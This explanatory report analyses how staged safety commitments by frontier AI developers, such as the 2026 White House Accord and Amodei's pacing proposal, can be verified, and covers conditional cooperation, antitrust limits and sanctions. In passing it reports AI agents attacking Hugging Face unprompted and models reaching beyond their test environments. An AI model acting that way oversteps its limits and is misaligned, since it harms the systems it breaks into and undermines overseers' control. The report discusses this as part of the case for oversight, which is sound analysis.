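# Verifying staged commitments by AI developers and responding to feigned cooperation

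## What is a staged commitment by an AI developer, and what would count as feigning one?

A staged commitment is a promise divided into steps, each due on a set date or when a stated condition is met. In 2026, several frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models) made such promises about outside audits, internal controls and how fast they improve their models. They did so voluntarily and mostly without naming a penalty for failure. Everyone else therefore has to work out whether a developer is keeping its word, and what to do if it only appears to be.

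Spelled out in full, a staged commitment has five parts:

- **The step:** what the developer will do. If the wording lets an outsider say whether it happened, the step is a milestone.
- **The condition:** what has to be true before the developer owes the step.
- **The due date:** how long the developer then has.
- **The checker:** someone other than the developer who establishes whether it took the step and whether the step worked.
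- **The consequence:** what a developer that misses the step can expect to happen.

Few real commitments contain all five parts. A missing part is weak evidence of bad faith, since people leave things out of one-page documents for many reasons. But each omission can lead honest readers to disagree later about whether the developer kept its promise.

Conditions come in three kinds, and they fail in different ways. The simplest is a date. In December 2026, the signatories of a White House agreement committed to hiring an external auditor by the end of that month, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A date makes it clear when a step is due, but it isn't tied to danger, so a model may become hazardous well before it or long after.

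A capability condition fixes this by linking the step to what the developer's models can do. For example, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in September that the company now prepares a "safety case" (an explicit argument that the work is safe enough to go ahead) before any large run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that it expects to raise a model's capabilities meaningfully. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* summarises the statement. This practice times the precaution to the risk. However, on this description OpenAI itself forms the expectation, and a developer that expects little from a run does not have to prepare a safety case for it.

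The third kind of condition is what others do. According to The Indian Express, Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, argues that American companies should not slow down unilaterally while Chinese laboratories remain free to advance. Conditional cooperation, which means keeping to an arrangement only as long as the others do, is legitimate. But it gives a developer a reason for inaction that outsiders will struggle to test, because they would also have to know what the rival is doing.

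### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Amodei of Anthropic and, for OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman rather than Altman. Several others came to the White House that day but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of AMD and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*).

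The text fills about a page. Its core is four "layers of controls and audits", most of whose wording appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

1. Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of models (alignment being, roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they are also to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
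2. An internal team that makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company remedies any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all this, receives the reports of the internal teams and the external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

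The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

The Accord consists mostly of steps, which are only one of the five parts of a staged commitment. It had no due dates when the executives signed it, though some of the steps were given dates at the December meeting. It attaches no condition to the layers. The third layer provides a checker for a company's controls, but nobody is assigned to check the third layer. National Law Review notes that the text lacks auditor qualifications, standards of independence, testing methods, any duty to publish the results, and a federal agency to supervise compliance. The Accord also contains no penalties. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* cites Luiza Jarovsky, who works on AI governance and observed that the signatories neither defined "alignment" and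 "robust internal controls" nor proposed a way to measure them. It also cites the psychologist Gary Marcus, who pointed out that the text doesn't mention slowing down, which some of the same companies had been advocating two weeks earlier.

The companies that signed Trump's AI safety pact did make a commitment, but it is unclear how much each must do to honour it, and to whose satisfaction. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, doubts that they promised anything. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers, and a government lawyer would strike both words from a draft because nobody can ever show them to be false. The firmer "will" appears only where the companies agree to hold meetings. This is a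 good point, but it goes slightly too far, because the signatories add near the end, in a passage that The Western Journal also quotes, that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it.

### Amodei's three steps and Altman's match

The other running example is older by seventeen days and more ambitious. On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that developers slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to contribute heavily to building their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. By "pacing" he did not mean a halt to training. He meant that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders should confirm that they had done so. He set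 out three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outside assessors ongoing, "employee-like" access. The team verifies that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, reports incidents, and helps to assess the alignment of finished models and of the training processes behind them.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
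3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, so far as this is possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Only the first step binds Anthropic alone. Amodei wrote that the company was committing to it unilaterally and "now", and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. He specified that the evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

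The second step requires rivals to agree. Some kinds of coordination also require government permission, because competitors who jointly limit their output may break antitrust law. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver. Constantin adds that the EU abolished individual exemptions of this type in 2004, so developers cannot request an equivalent in Europe. The third step depends on states. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons, and perhaps working up to a mutual "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves.

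If the second and third steps never happen, Anthropic will have broken no promise. It would be unfair to hold that against the company, since coordination works this way. But anyone who wants to test Anthropic's sincerity must therefore rely mainly on the first step.

Altman answered the same day in a post that *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", called a commitment to "independent evaluators with employee-like access" a great idea, and added, "we will do the same. We'll have more to share soon." In a longer statement a few days later, he said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting to earn the public's confidence. By saying this, he gave up the most convenient excuse for delay, which was that OpenAI had to wait for one or the other.

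The table sets the three promises of outside scrutiny side by side.

| | Accord, third layer | Amodei's first step | Altman's match |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Step** | Work with an independent auditor or evaluator | Ongoing, employee-like access for embedded evaluators | "The same" |
| **Condition** | None | None | None |
| **Due date** | None at signing; end of December 2026 for hiring an auditor, added later | "Now" | None; more news "soon" |
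| **Checker of the promise itself** | None named | The evaluators, who may publish | None named |
| **Consequence** | None | Adverse publicity, if the evaluators publish | None named |

Altman's pledge is the shortest of the three, and the term "employee-like" makes it the most demanding in one respect. Any office worker can apply that standard, because they know that employees stay for years, read internal messages and talk to whichever colleagues they like. An auditor can satisfy the Accord with a visit and a questionnaire.

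### Outputs and outcomes

All three promises concern outputs, which are things a company can do, such as hiring an auditor. The public wants those outputs to produce outcomes, which are changes such as fewer cases in which models break into computer systems without authorization.

Most of the Accord commits the companies to outputs (a team, an auditor, a committee). The exception is in the first layer, where they commit to a demanding outcome, ensuring that their models do not hack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that three of the signatories had already disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. A company could set up all four layers by the agreed dates and still have another such incident afterwards.

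The incident would clearly be a breach if the commitment is judged by its outcome, but not if it is judged by its outputs. Even then, it would not show that the company had been pretending, because sincere controls can fail too. Outputs are easy to observe but also easy to fake. Outcomes are what matters, but they reflect luck and technical difficulty as well as effort. An observer who looks at only one of the two will therefore misjudge some companies.

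### Who makes, receives and checks the promises

Developers make the promises. Their rivals are one audience for these promises, which often depend on what the rivals do. Some important rivals are outside the Accord, which does not bind Microsoft or any Chinese laboratory.

Governments can have several roles at once. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the Trump administration signed the Accord and later set dates with the companies, yet Trump still opposes federal legislation. California took OpenAI to court in November over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A developer may therefore face a lenient government and a strict one at the same time.

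Evaluators are the outside organisations that do the checking, such as METR, which tests frontier models and which Amodei named as a candidate. National Law Review observes that an evaluator hired and paid by the company differs from one appointed by a public body, even if both do careful work. The Accord does not require anyone to publish an audit, so most of the public will have to rely on what the companies choose to tell them.

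These audiences see different evidence. An evaluator working inside the company may quickly discover that a safety programme has little substance, which a legislator would not learn from reading the press release.

### Feigned cooperation and its look-alikes

Feigned cooperation means giving signs of cooperation to gain time or avoid a sanction, without intending to deliver. Because the definition depends on intention, a developer that promises sincerely and delivers nothing has not feigned cooperation. A developer that promises insincerely has, even if it ends up delivering because the pressure it hoped to escape continued.

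Four other things produce the same missed or half-kept step:

- **Inability.** The developer meant to do it and cannot, for instance because the access it promised would expose secrets it must protect.
- **Slow delivery.** It means to do it and is late.
- **Open renegotiation.** It tells the other parties that it wants different terms, and says why.
- **A changed mind.** It meant the promise when it made it and no longer does.

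The last of these can become feigning. If a developer changes its mind and says so, it has withdrawn from the arrangement, and the others can react. But if it keeps reassuring them, it has been feigning since the day it changed its mind, even if its original promise was honest.

OpenAI's conduct in November 2026 shows how hard it is to tell a staged commitment from a feigned one. The company announced that staff from four outside organisations would become embedded assessors. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers said the access fell well short of Altman's vow. OpenAI answered that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

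That answer fits slow delivery. OpenAI also said that it had to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, which suggests at least partial inability. Open renegotiation fits less well, because a company that is openly renegotiating a promise has to mention it. The blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the Accord and did not mention the pledge of 12 September. Thezvi took the omission as a sign that OpenAI was retreating from the pledge, but hoped that the pilot would lead to something better.

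He also quotes Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI employee, who had watched outside auditors haggle with the company over small improvements in access. Balesni asked colleagues why these talks were needed after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. This inside testimony counts against the most charitable reading. But it would fit any of three explanations: the leadership changed its mind, the pledge was never serious, or nobody in a large company turned the chief executive's Saturday post into instructions.

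The same four agreements plausibly count both as early delivery of the Accord's third layer and as a shortfall on Altman's pledge. A developer with two overlapping promises can truthfully cite its progress on the looser one.

Motives matter as well as results because each case calls for a different response. A developer that is unable to take a step needs help, or a different step that achieves the same end. One that is slow needs a new date and interim checks. Renegotiation calls for bargaining, in which the other parties can ask for something in return. If a developer announces a change of mind, rivals who had made their own restraint conditional are free to reconsider it. Only feigning calls for a sanction aimed at the deception itself, and for an end to the credit the developer was getting for its promises.

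If a government punishes honest delay as fraud, developers will learn to promise less, or to promise in words like "believe" and "should". If it treats a feigning developer as merely late and grants an extension, the developer gets the time it was feigning to gain. The two are usually hard to tell apart in the first weeks, since a sincere developer and an insincere one can both issue an announcement, hold a meeting and start a small pilot.

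## When does it pay developers to cooperate on condition that others do?

A developer that intends to keep its commitments still has to decide whether it can risk doing so while its rivals may be breaking theirs. Game theorists can answer this fairly exactly in the simplest case, and the answer depends largely on how long cheating can go undetected.

### Two developers and a delay

Suppose two frontier developers have agreed to hold back, say by not starting a large training run until outside evaluators have cleared the previous one. Each quarter, each developer either keeps to the agreement or secretly breaks it. If both keep to it, each earns c. If only one cheats, it earns t, because it gains ground on its rival, and the rival earns s. Once the rival finds out, both race, and each earns p from then on. The payoffs rank t > c > p > s, so cheating on a rival that holds back earns more than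 mutual restraint, which earns more than racing.

This is the prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Repetition changes this because a side that cheats can lose the benefits of future cooperation. How strongly that loss deters cheating depends on the discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of a payoff of 1 next quarter, and on the detection lag L, the number of quarters before the rival discovers the cheating.

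A developer that always keeps to the agreement earns c every quarter, which is worth c/(1 − d) today. One that cheats earns t for L quarters, worth t(1 − d^L)/(1 − d), and then p for ever, worth p·d^L/(1 − d). Multiplying everything by (1 − d), restraint pays if

c ≥ t(1 − d^L) + p·d^L,

which rearranges to

d^L ≥ (t − c)/(t − p).

The right-hand side compares what a developer gains by cheating instead of honestly holding back (t − c) with what it loses when its rival finds out (t − p). The left-hand side is the weight the cheating developer gives today to everything that happens after discovery. That weight shrinks as the lag grows.

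If t = 5, c = 3 and p = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. With d at 0.9 per quarter, keeping the agreement is worth more than cheating if the lag is six quarters (0.9^6 is about 0.53) but not if it is seven (0.9^7 is about 0.48). Keeping the agreement is worth 30 today, while cheating is worth 28.7 with a lag of six quarters and 30.9 with a lag of seven. With d at 0.8, keeping the agreement is worth more if the lag is three quarters (0.8^3 is about 0.51) but not if it is four (0.8^4 is about 0.41).

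The other payoffs matter as much as patience does:

| Payoffs (c = 3 throughout) | (t − c)/(t − p) | Longest lag at d = 0.9 | Longest lag at d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 5, p = 1 | 0.50 | 6 quarters | 3 quarters |
| Larger prize for cheating: t = 9, p = 1 | 0.75 | 2 quarters | 1 quarter |
| Worse race: t = 5, p = −3 | 0.25 | 13 quarters | 6 quarters |

At d = 0.9, a developer that expects an open race to be disastrous has reason to stay honest even if its rival would need three years to catch it cheating. A developer that expects cheating to win it the market has reason to stay honest only if its rival can catch it within six months. How far others can rely on a developer therefore depends partly on what its leaders really believe about the dangers of AI. Because these values differ between parties, a pact is stable only if even the member most tempted to cheat has reason to comply.

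The discount factor, d, also reflects both a developer's patience and the chance that the race will continue into the next quarter. A developer that discounts money at 2 per cent a quarter and sees an 8 per cent chance each quarter that the race will end has a d of about 0.9. If its estimate of that chance rises to 18 per cent, d drops to about 0.8 and the tolerable lag halves. Restraint is therefore most likely to break down when developers believe the race is nearly over.

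Two limits of the calculation deserve mention. It shows that restraint can hold, not that it will: if each developer expects the other to cheat, both race, and neither has reason to regret it. It also keeps t fixed, which flatters the pact. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, puts the doubling time for the length of task that AI systems can reliably complete at roughly four months. At that pace, a lag of six quarters gives a cheat four or five doublings, and its last undetected quarter may be worth far more than its first. (The calculation also assumes that nobody accuses an honest partner by mistake. Forgiving strategies for noisy evidence come up under "What can be done when cooperation appears to be feigned?".)

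### Why it helps to start small

An honest developer doesn't know whether restraint pays for its rival, so its decision also depends on the fourth payoff, s. Suppose s is −5, since a company that falls behind a cheat can lose its business, and d and the lag are still 0.9 and six quarters. Compared with racing, the developer then loses 28 in today's terms by trusting a cheat and gains 20 by trusting an honest partner. It should sign only if it is at least 58 per cent sure that the other side is honest.

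The two developers could instead begin with a pact a tenth of the size and move to the full one after six quarters if neither has discovered any cheating. A developer would then lose only 2.8 if its rival cheated during the trial, and would still gain 11.6 if the rival was honest, because most of the benefit comes later. Signing is now worthwhile if the developer is at least 20 per cent confident that its rival is honest. The trial has to last at least as long as the detection lag, because a shorter one would end before any cheating came to light, and the developer would move to the full pact having learned nothing new about its rival.

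The economist Joel Watson developed the general theory in two papers, *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002). In his model, the stakes of a partnership can vary over time, and each partner is unsure whether the other wants a lasting relationship or a chance to betray them. Watson showed that two partners who both want to cooperate can do so if the stakes start low enough, even if each is pessimistic about the other at first. In the 2002 paper, the partners fix the schedule of rising stakes in advance. In the 1999 paper, they can renegotiate it along the way, and they still start small.

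The low early stakes limit what a trusting partner can lose. They also show who delivers, but only if cheats defect early, which depends on how fast the stakes rise. A cheat that can take a one-off gain in proportion to the current stakes does better to wait if the stakes grow by more than a factor of 1/d each quarter, where d is its quarterly discount factor. At d = 0.9 the limit is about 11 per cent a quarter, and it is lower if the cheat also profits from cooperation while it waits. Raising the stakes from a tenth of their full level to the whole at 11 per cent a quarter takes 22 quarters, or five and a half years, and few people in AI would plan on having that long. A faster schedule still limits early losses, but it gives less evidence about who can be trusted in the later stages.

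A small step reveals little about a developer's intentions if it is so easy that a developer planning to cheat would take it too. Attending a meeting about standards is one example.

### Who goes first

Watson's partners move together, but in practice, often nobody wants to move first. During the Cold War, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out, which he called graduated reciprocation, in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). Under his proposal, one superpower begins with a small conciliatory act. It announces the act in advance, explains that it is part of a policy of reducing tension, and invites the other side to respond, without making the act depend on a response. It then carries out the act on schedule and in a form that the other side can check. If the other side reciprocates, the next act can be larger. If the other side exploits the gesture, the initiator resists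 to a matching degree and then resumes its conciliatory acts. Throughout, it keeps enough strength to defend itself.

The usual example is President Kennedy's announcement in June 1963 that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet Union answered with gestures of its own, and in August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni read the episode as an experiment in Osgood's method. But it is a single case, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments only eight months before.

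Amodei's first step looks a lot like an Osgood initiative, and Altman answered it with a pledge. But Osgood intended each side to respond to the other's actions with actions of its own. Under his rules, a rival should base the size of its next concession on how much access OpenAI's evaluators actually get, which so far is less than Altman's post suggested.

### The last stage

Starting small lets a developer that intends to cheat keep every small promise, earn trust, and then break the promise that matters. The problem looks worse in theory. If both sides know which stage is last, both will cheat in it because they have no future cooperation to protect. Since they expect this, they have no reason to cooperate in the stage before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier stage.

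In AI, the temptation to defect is plausibly largest in the last stages. Anthropic calls the incentive to defect quietly from a pause "enormous", because a developer that continues while the others stop could take the lead. In the table above, raising t from 5 to 9 cuts the tolerable lag from six quarters to two.

One reply is to have no known last stage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty of unlimited duration with a review conference every three years. The parties therefore cannot reason backwards from an end date set by the treaty. But if one party can build a system that settles the contest, the game still has a last round.

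A better reply is that designers can shorten the detection lag before raising the stakes. A pact with a prize of t = 9 is stable at d = 0.9 if early stages have cut the lag to two quarters. The order of the stages then matters more than their number. Stages that improve detection should come first, and the stakes should rise only when detection is good enough for them. Splitting the final stage into smaller ones, where possible, helps in the same way. Developers can easily give evaluators access in small steps, but publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is a single step that cannot be partly undone.

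The parties can also remove the means of cheating. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and, in that time, hand over its large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently inoperable. They cite a discouraging precedent, since North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, continued its weapons programme and endured the sanctions. Outside penalties can also make cheating less attractive, and the section "How can sanctions be set up as tripwires?" covers their size.

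None of these replies works if the prize for cheating is large enough. With c = 3, p = 1 and d = 0.9, restraint fails once t exceeds 21, even if the rival discovers the cheating within one quarter. How far staged cooperation can go therefore depends partly on whether a secret lead of a few months is worth a few times as much as mutual restraint or worth nearly everything. People who expect AI systems to improve themselves rapidly tend to think it is worth nearly everything. If they are right, staged pacts are most useful for building verification before the temptation gets that large.

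### How AI proposals state their conditions

In its June essay, Anthropic listed conditions for a coordinated pause. Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. A credible pause would also have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The company wrote that if the necessary verification systems existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided the others verifiably did so too.

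These are sensible conditions. The repeated game supports the emphasis on verification, and the essay concedes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. But "we expect that we would" is weaker than a promise, and Anthropic did not specify what would trigger a pause, when it would end or who would adjudicate. It also made its restraint depend on systems that do not exist yet, so a company that never wanted to pause could write the same paragraph and wait for those systems. In the meantime, outsiders can check whether Anthropic keeps a separate undertaking in the essay, to do research and help build them.

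The demand for wide membership is harder to dismiss as an excuse. Anthropic argues that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who is in front. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the United States and China without global enforcement might give them a couple of years before the next competitor caught up. A pause among a few developers can therefore have some value, but only for a limited time, and the members know roughly how long.

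Under a proposal that circulated in May 2026, individual researchers at the leading American and Chinese laboratories, rather than the companies themselves, would pledge to stop working on AI capabilities for a set number of months. The pledge would take effect only if the number of signatories across those laboratories reached a threshold. A website would show the number of signatures at each laboratory, without naming the laboratory, so that signatories could see how close they were to the threshold. An anonymous survey would come first, to find out what terms researchers could accept.

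A threshold protects people from being the only one to stop, which removes the payoff s. It does not change t, the temptation to carry on once everyone else has stopped. This may not matter for a researcher who sincerely fears the technology, because carrying on alone has little appeal and the only real obstacle was the fear of being the only one to stop. Companies in a race do face that temptation, so a threshold would help them less.

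The pledge has practical problems too. Signing carries little risk while the threshold seems out of reach, so an early count may include people who would not walk out. Anyone who does walk out could lose their job, foreign staff in the United States could lose their visas soon afterwards, and researchers in China might face worse. The threshold is also hard to set, because with a low one too few people would stop work to slow development, and a high one might never be reached.

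MIRI's staged implementation, which Scher and colleagues set out in Appendix C of their report, is about states. They call it a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. It has six stages:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They begin to track AI chips and to develop methods of verification.
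2. They open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential annual disclosures about their most consequential AI systems, and notify each other before major training runs.
3. They negotiate binding limits and test ways of verifying how chips are used. Other countries make commitments of their own.
4. The full agreement takes effect. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a count of the arithmetic operations used in training) and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22.
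5. The world uses the time to solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. It puts the solutions into practice.

The stages are in the right order by the standard of the previous section, since the parties build up their means of detection in the first three and accept serious limits only in the fourth. But most of the temptation to cheat comes with the fourth stage, because it is a much larger step than the others. Stage three ends with talks and tests, while stage four bans new training runs on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that, by the report's own figures, used about four times the permitted amount of compute.

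The plan is also not a full staged commitment, because it does not state what must be true before the parties move from one stage to the next, how long each stage may last, or what one side may do if the other delays. A government that wanted to gain time could stay in stage two for years, exchanging disclosures, without breaking any rule.

### Why a pact between developers may be illegal

All this assumes that rivals can legally make a pact. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they condemn some types, such as agreements to restrict output, "per se", without considering any justification.

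Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause could fall into this category, because rivals would be promising one another to hold back new models. Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. An engineering society that had banned its members from competitive bidding argued that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering, but the Supreme Court rejected this in 1978 as an attack on the basic policy of the Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient where the risk is catastrophic and falls on outsiders. Still, a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and claims by state attorneys general and private plaintiffs whom the federal government does not control.

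The features that make a pause effective also make it legally dangerous. Felstead lists commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection, all of which help prove that an agreement exists. Price-fixing cartels and safety pacts share these features because their members face the same inequality. Each member gains by cheating until the others find out.

How much risk the developers run depends on the design. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, goes through four versions of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities sets off a pause:

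| Version | What the developers do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They contract with one another to pause when any member's model fails | High: a court may condemn it per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each contracts separately with the same auditor and pauses when the auditor reports a failure, including a rival's | In between, because one firm's failure still restricts another's output |
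| Legal requirement | They pause because the law obliges them to | None |

Osgood's method counts as voluntary pausing as long as each developer decides alone, which gives it a legal advantage over any negotiated pact. Independent decisions may be harder to distinguish from an agreement if one chief executive publicly proposes a common speed limit and another publicly accepts. Embedded evaluators raise little legal difficulty because, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes, they do not require competitors to coordinate. The evaluators are also the part of Amodei's plan that could shorten the detection lag.

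### Ways round the obstacle

The easiest option is to design and describe the agreement differently. Holland & Knight point out that a promise to slow down together looks very different to a court from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the laboratories put themselves in a difficult position by stressing the slowdown, when they could have proposed common safety protocols and let slower releases follow. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic. He argues that agreements to prevent catastrophe are already protected by the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which tolerates restrictions that a legitimate joint project needs.

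Companies that cooperate on a common standard may also agree not to exceed it. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. A pact on AI safety should therefore set a minimum that every member is free to exceed.

The waiver Amodei requested would cover only "certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, and OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the companies did not need one to talk about safety. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a much broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal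 Trade Commission (FTC), had already said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption should make everyone "deeply suspicious", because the two together could shield them from new competitors.

Ferguson has a point, since a cartel would make the same request. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects statements from other current and former officials who believe that existing law leaves enough room for developers to cooperate on safety. They often have in mind something like sharing information about cyber threats, which the agencies approved in a 2014 policy statement. Mondaq notes that this precedent does not settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The officials are probably right that developers can share incident reports and test each other's models without a waiver, but they have not shown that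 developers can agree to limit how fast they develop AI.

Even without a waiver, the Justice Department and the FTC could issue guidance. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They opened an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026 and took comments until May, according to the newsletter article *The "Safety" Cartel*. Developers can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states how the department may respond to a specific plan. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, likewise sees several existing routes with different degrees of protection. But guidance and letters do not bind private plaintiffs. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading AI developers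 to slow progress.

Congress could offer firmer protection. Felstead suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees the rule of reason to registered research ventures and lets them limit damages to the actual loss. The act does not cover agreements that restrict output, so he would add a narrow exception for safety pauses that follow a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. A separate draft bill, modeled on a 2015 cybersecurity law, would exempt exchanges of information and assistance about frontier-model risks. That would help developers warn each other, but it is less clear that it would let them pause together.

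Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop when their models cross specified capability thresholds, because developers who stop to obey the law are not conspiring. He also considers it the least likely solution in the near term. With such a statute, American developers would not have to trust one another to stop, since each would know that the law bound the rest. The statute would not bind developers in China, so the American government would need its own pact to cover them.

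## How can sanctions be set up as tripwires?

Rivals in a pact already have one way to penalize a member that breaks its commitments, which is to stop cooperating themselves. Governments and the pact's members can add other penalties and agree in advance on a tripwire for each, meaning an observable event that triggers a stated response. Military strategists also use the term for a small border garrison that could not repel an invasion, but whose loss would leave the larger army behind it little choice but to fight.

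Suppose a developer has promised outside evaluators the logs of every large training run. The agreement might add that if the evaluators go without the logs for more than ten days in a quarter, they notify a regulator, who must then block the developer's next model release until thirty days after access returns. That rule has all six parts of a tripwire:

| Part | In the example | How a bad choice fails |
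|---|---|---|
| Observable event | The evaluators lose access to the logs | Outsiders cannot see an event such as "a weaker safety culture", so nobody can act on it |
| Threshold | More than ten days in a quarter | If it is too low, software faults set it off; if it is too high, the developer can hide a great deal below it |
| Who declares it crossed | The evaluators | Evaluators whom the developer pays may hesitate, and a rival may be too eager |
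| How automatic the response is | The regulator must act | A regulator with discretion becomes a target for lobbying |
| Size | A delayed release | A developer may treat a small sanction as a fee |
| How it is lifted | Thirty days after access returns | A sanction with no exit gives the developer no reason to restore access |

### Deciding before or after the breach

Punishing a breach often hurts the punisher too. A government may want the offending company to stay ahead of foreign rivals, and its own agencies may rely on the company's models. The company's lawyers will also propose talks. If the sanction is fixed in advance and the regulator has no choice about it, this pressure comes too late to change the response, and a developer that knows this has less reason to risk a breach. A fixed rule also treats every company the same way.

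But a rule written in advance also applies to cases that nobody foresaw. In the example, the developer can withhold logs for nine days in every quarter without any sanction, even if those are the days that matter. An honest company whose logs are destroyed in a data centre fire could lose its release date. A court that decides afterwards can ask why the logs were missing and what harm followed, but that takes months or years, and the developer can hope to settle in the meantime.

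Fixed sanctions suit breaches that are easy to define, such as a missed report or a refused visit. Where the question depends on motive or judgement, such as whether a company wrote its safety case in good faith, someone has to look at the facts before imposing a sanction.

### From capability thresholds to treaty triggers

The AI field first used tripwires to decide when precautions were needed, not to punish anyone. In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the approach, wrote a primer for the Carnegie Endowment on "if-then commitments". Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development until they are.

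His main example is a model whose advice could give a malicious actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer with such a model may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

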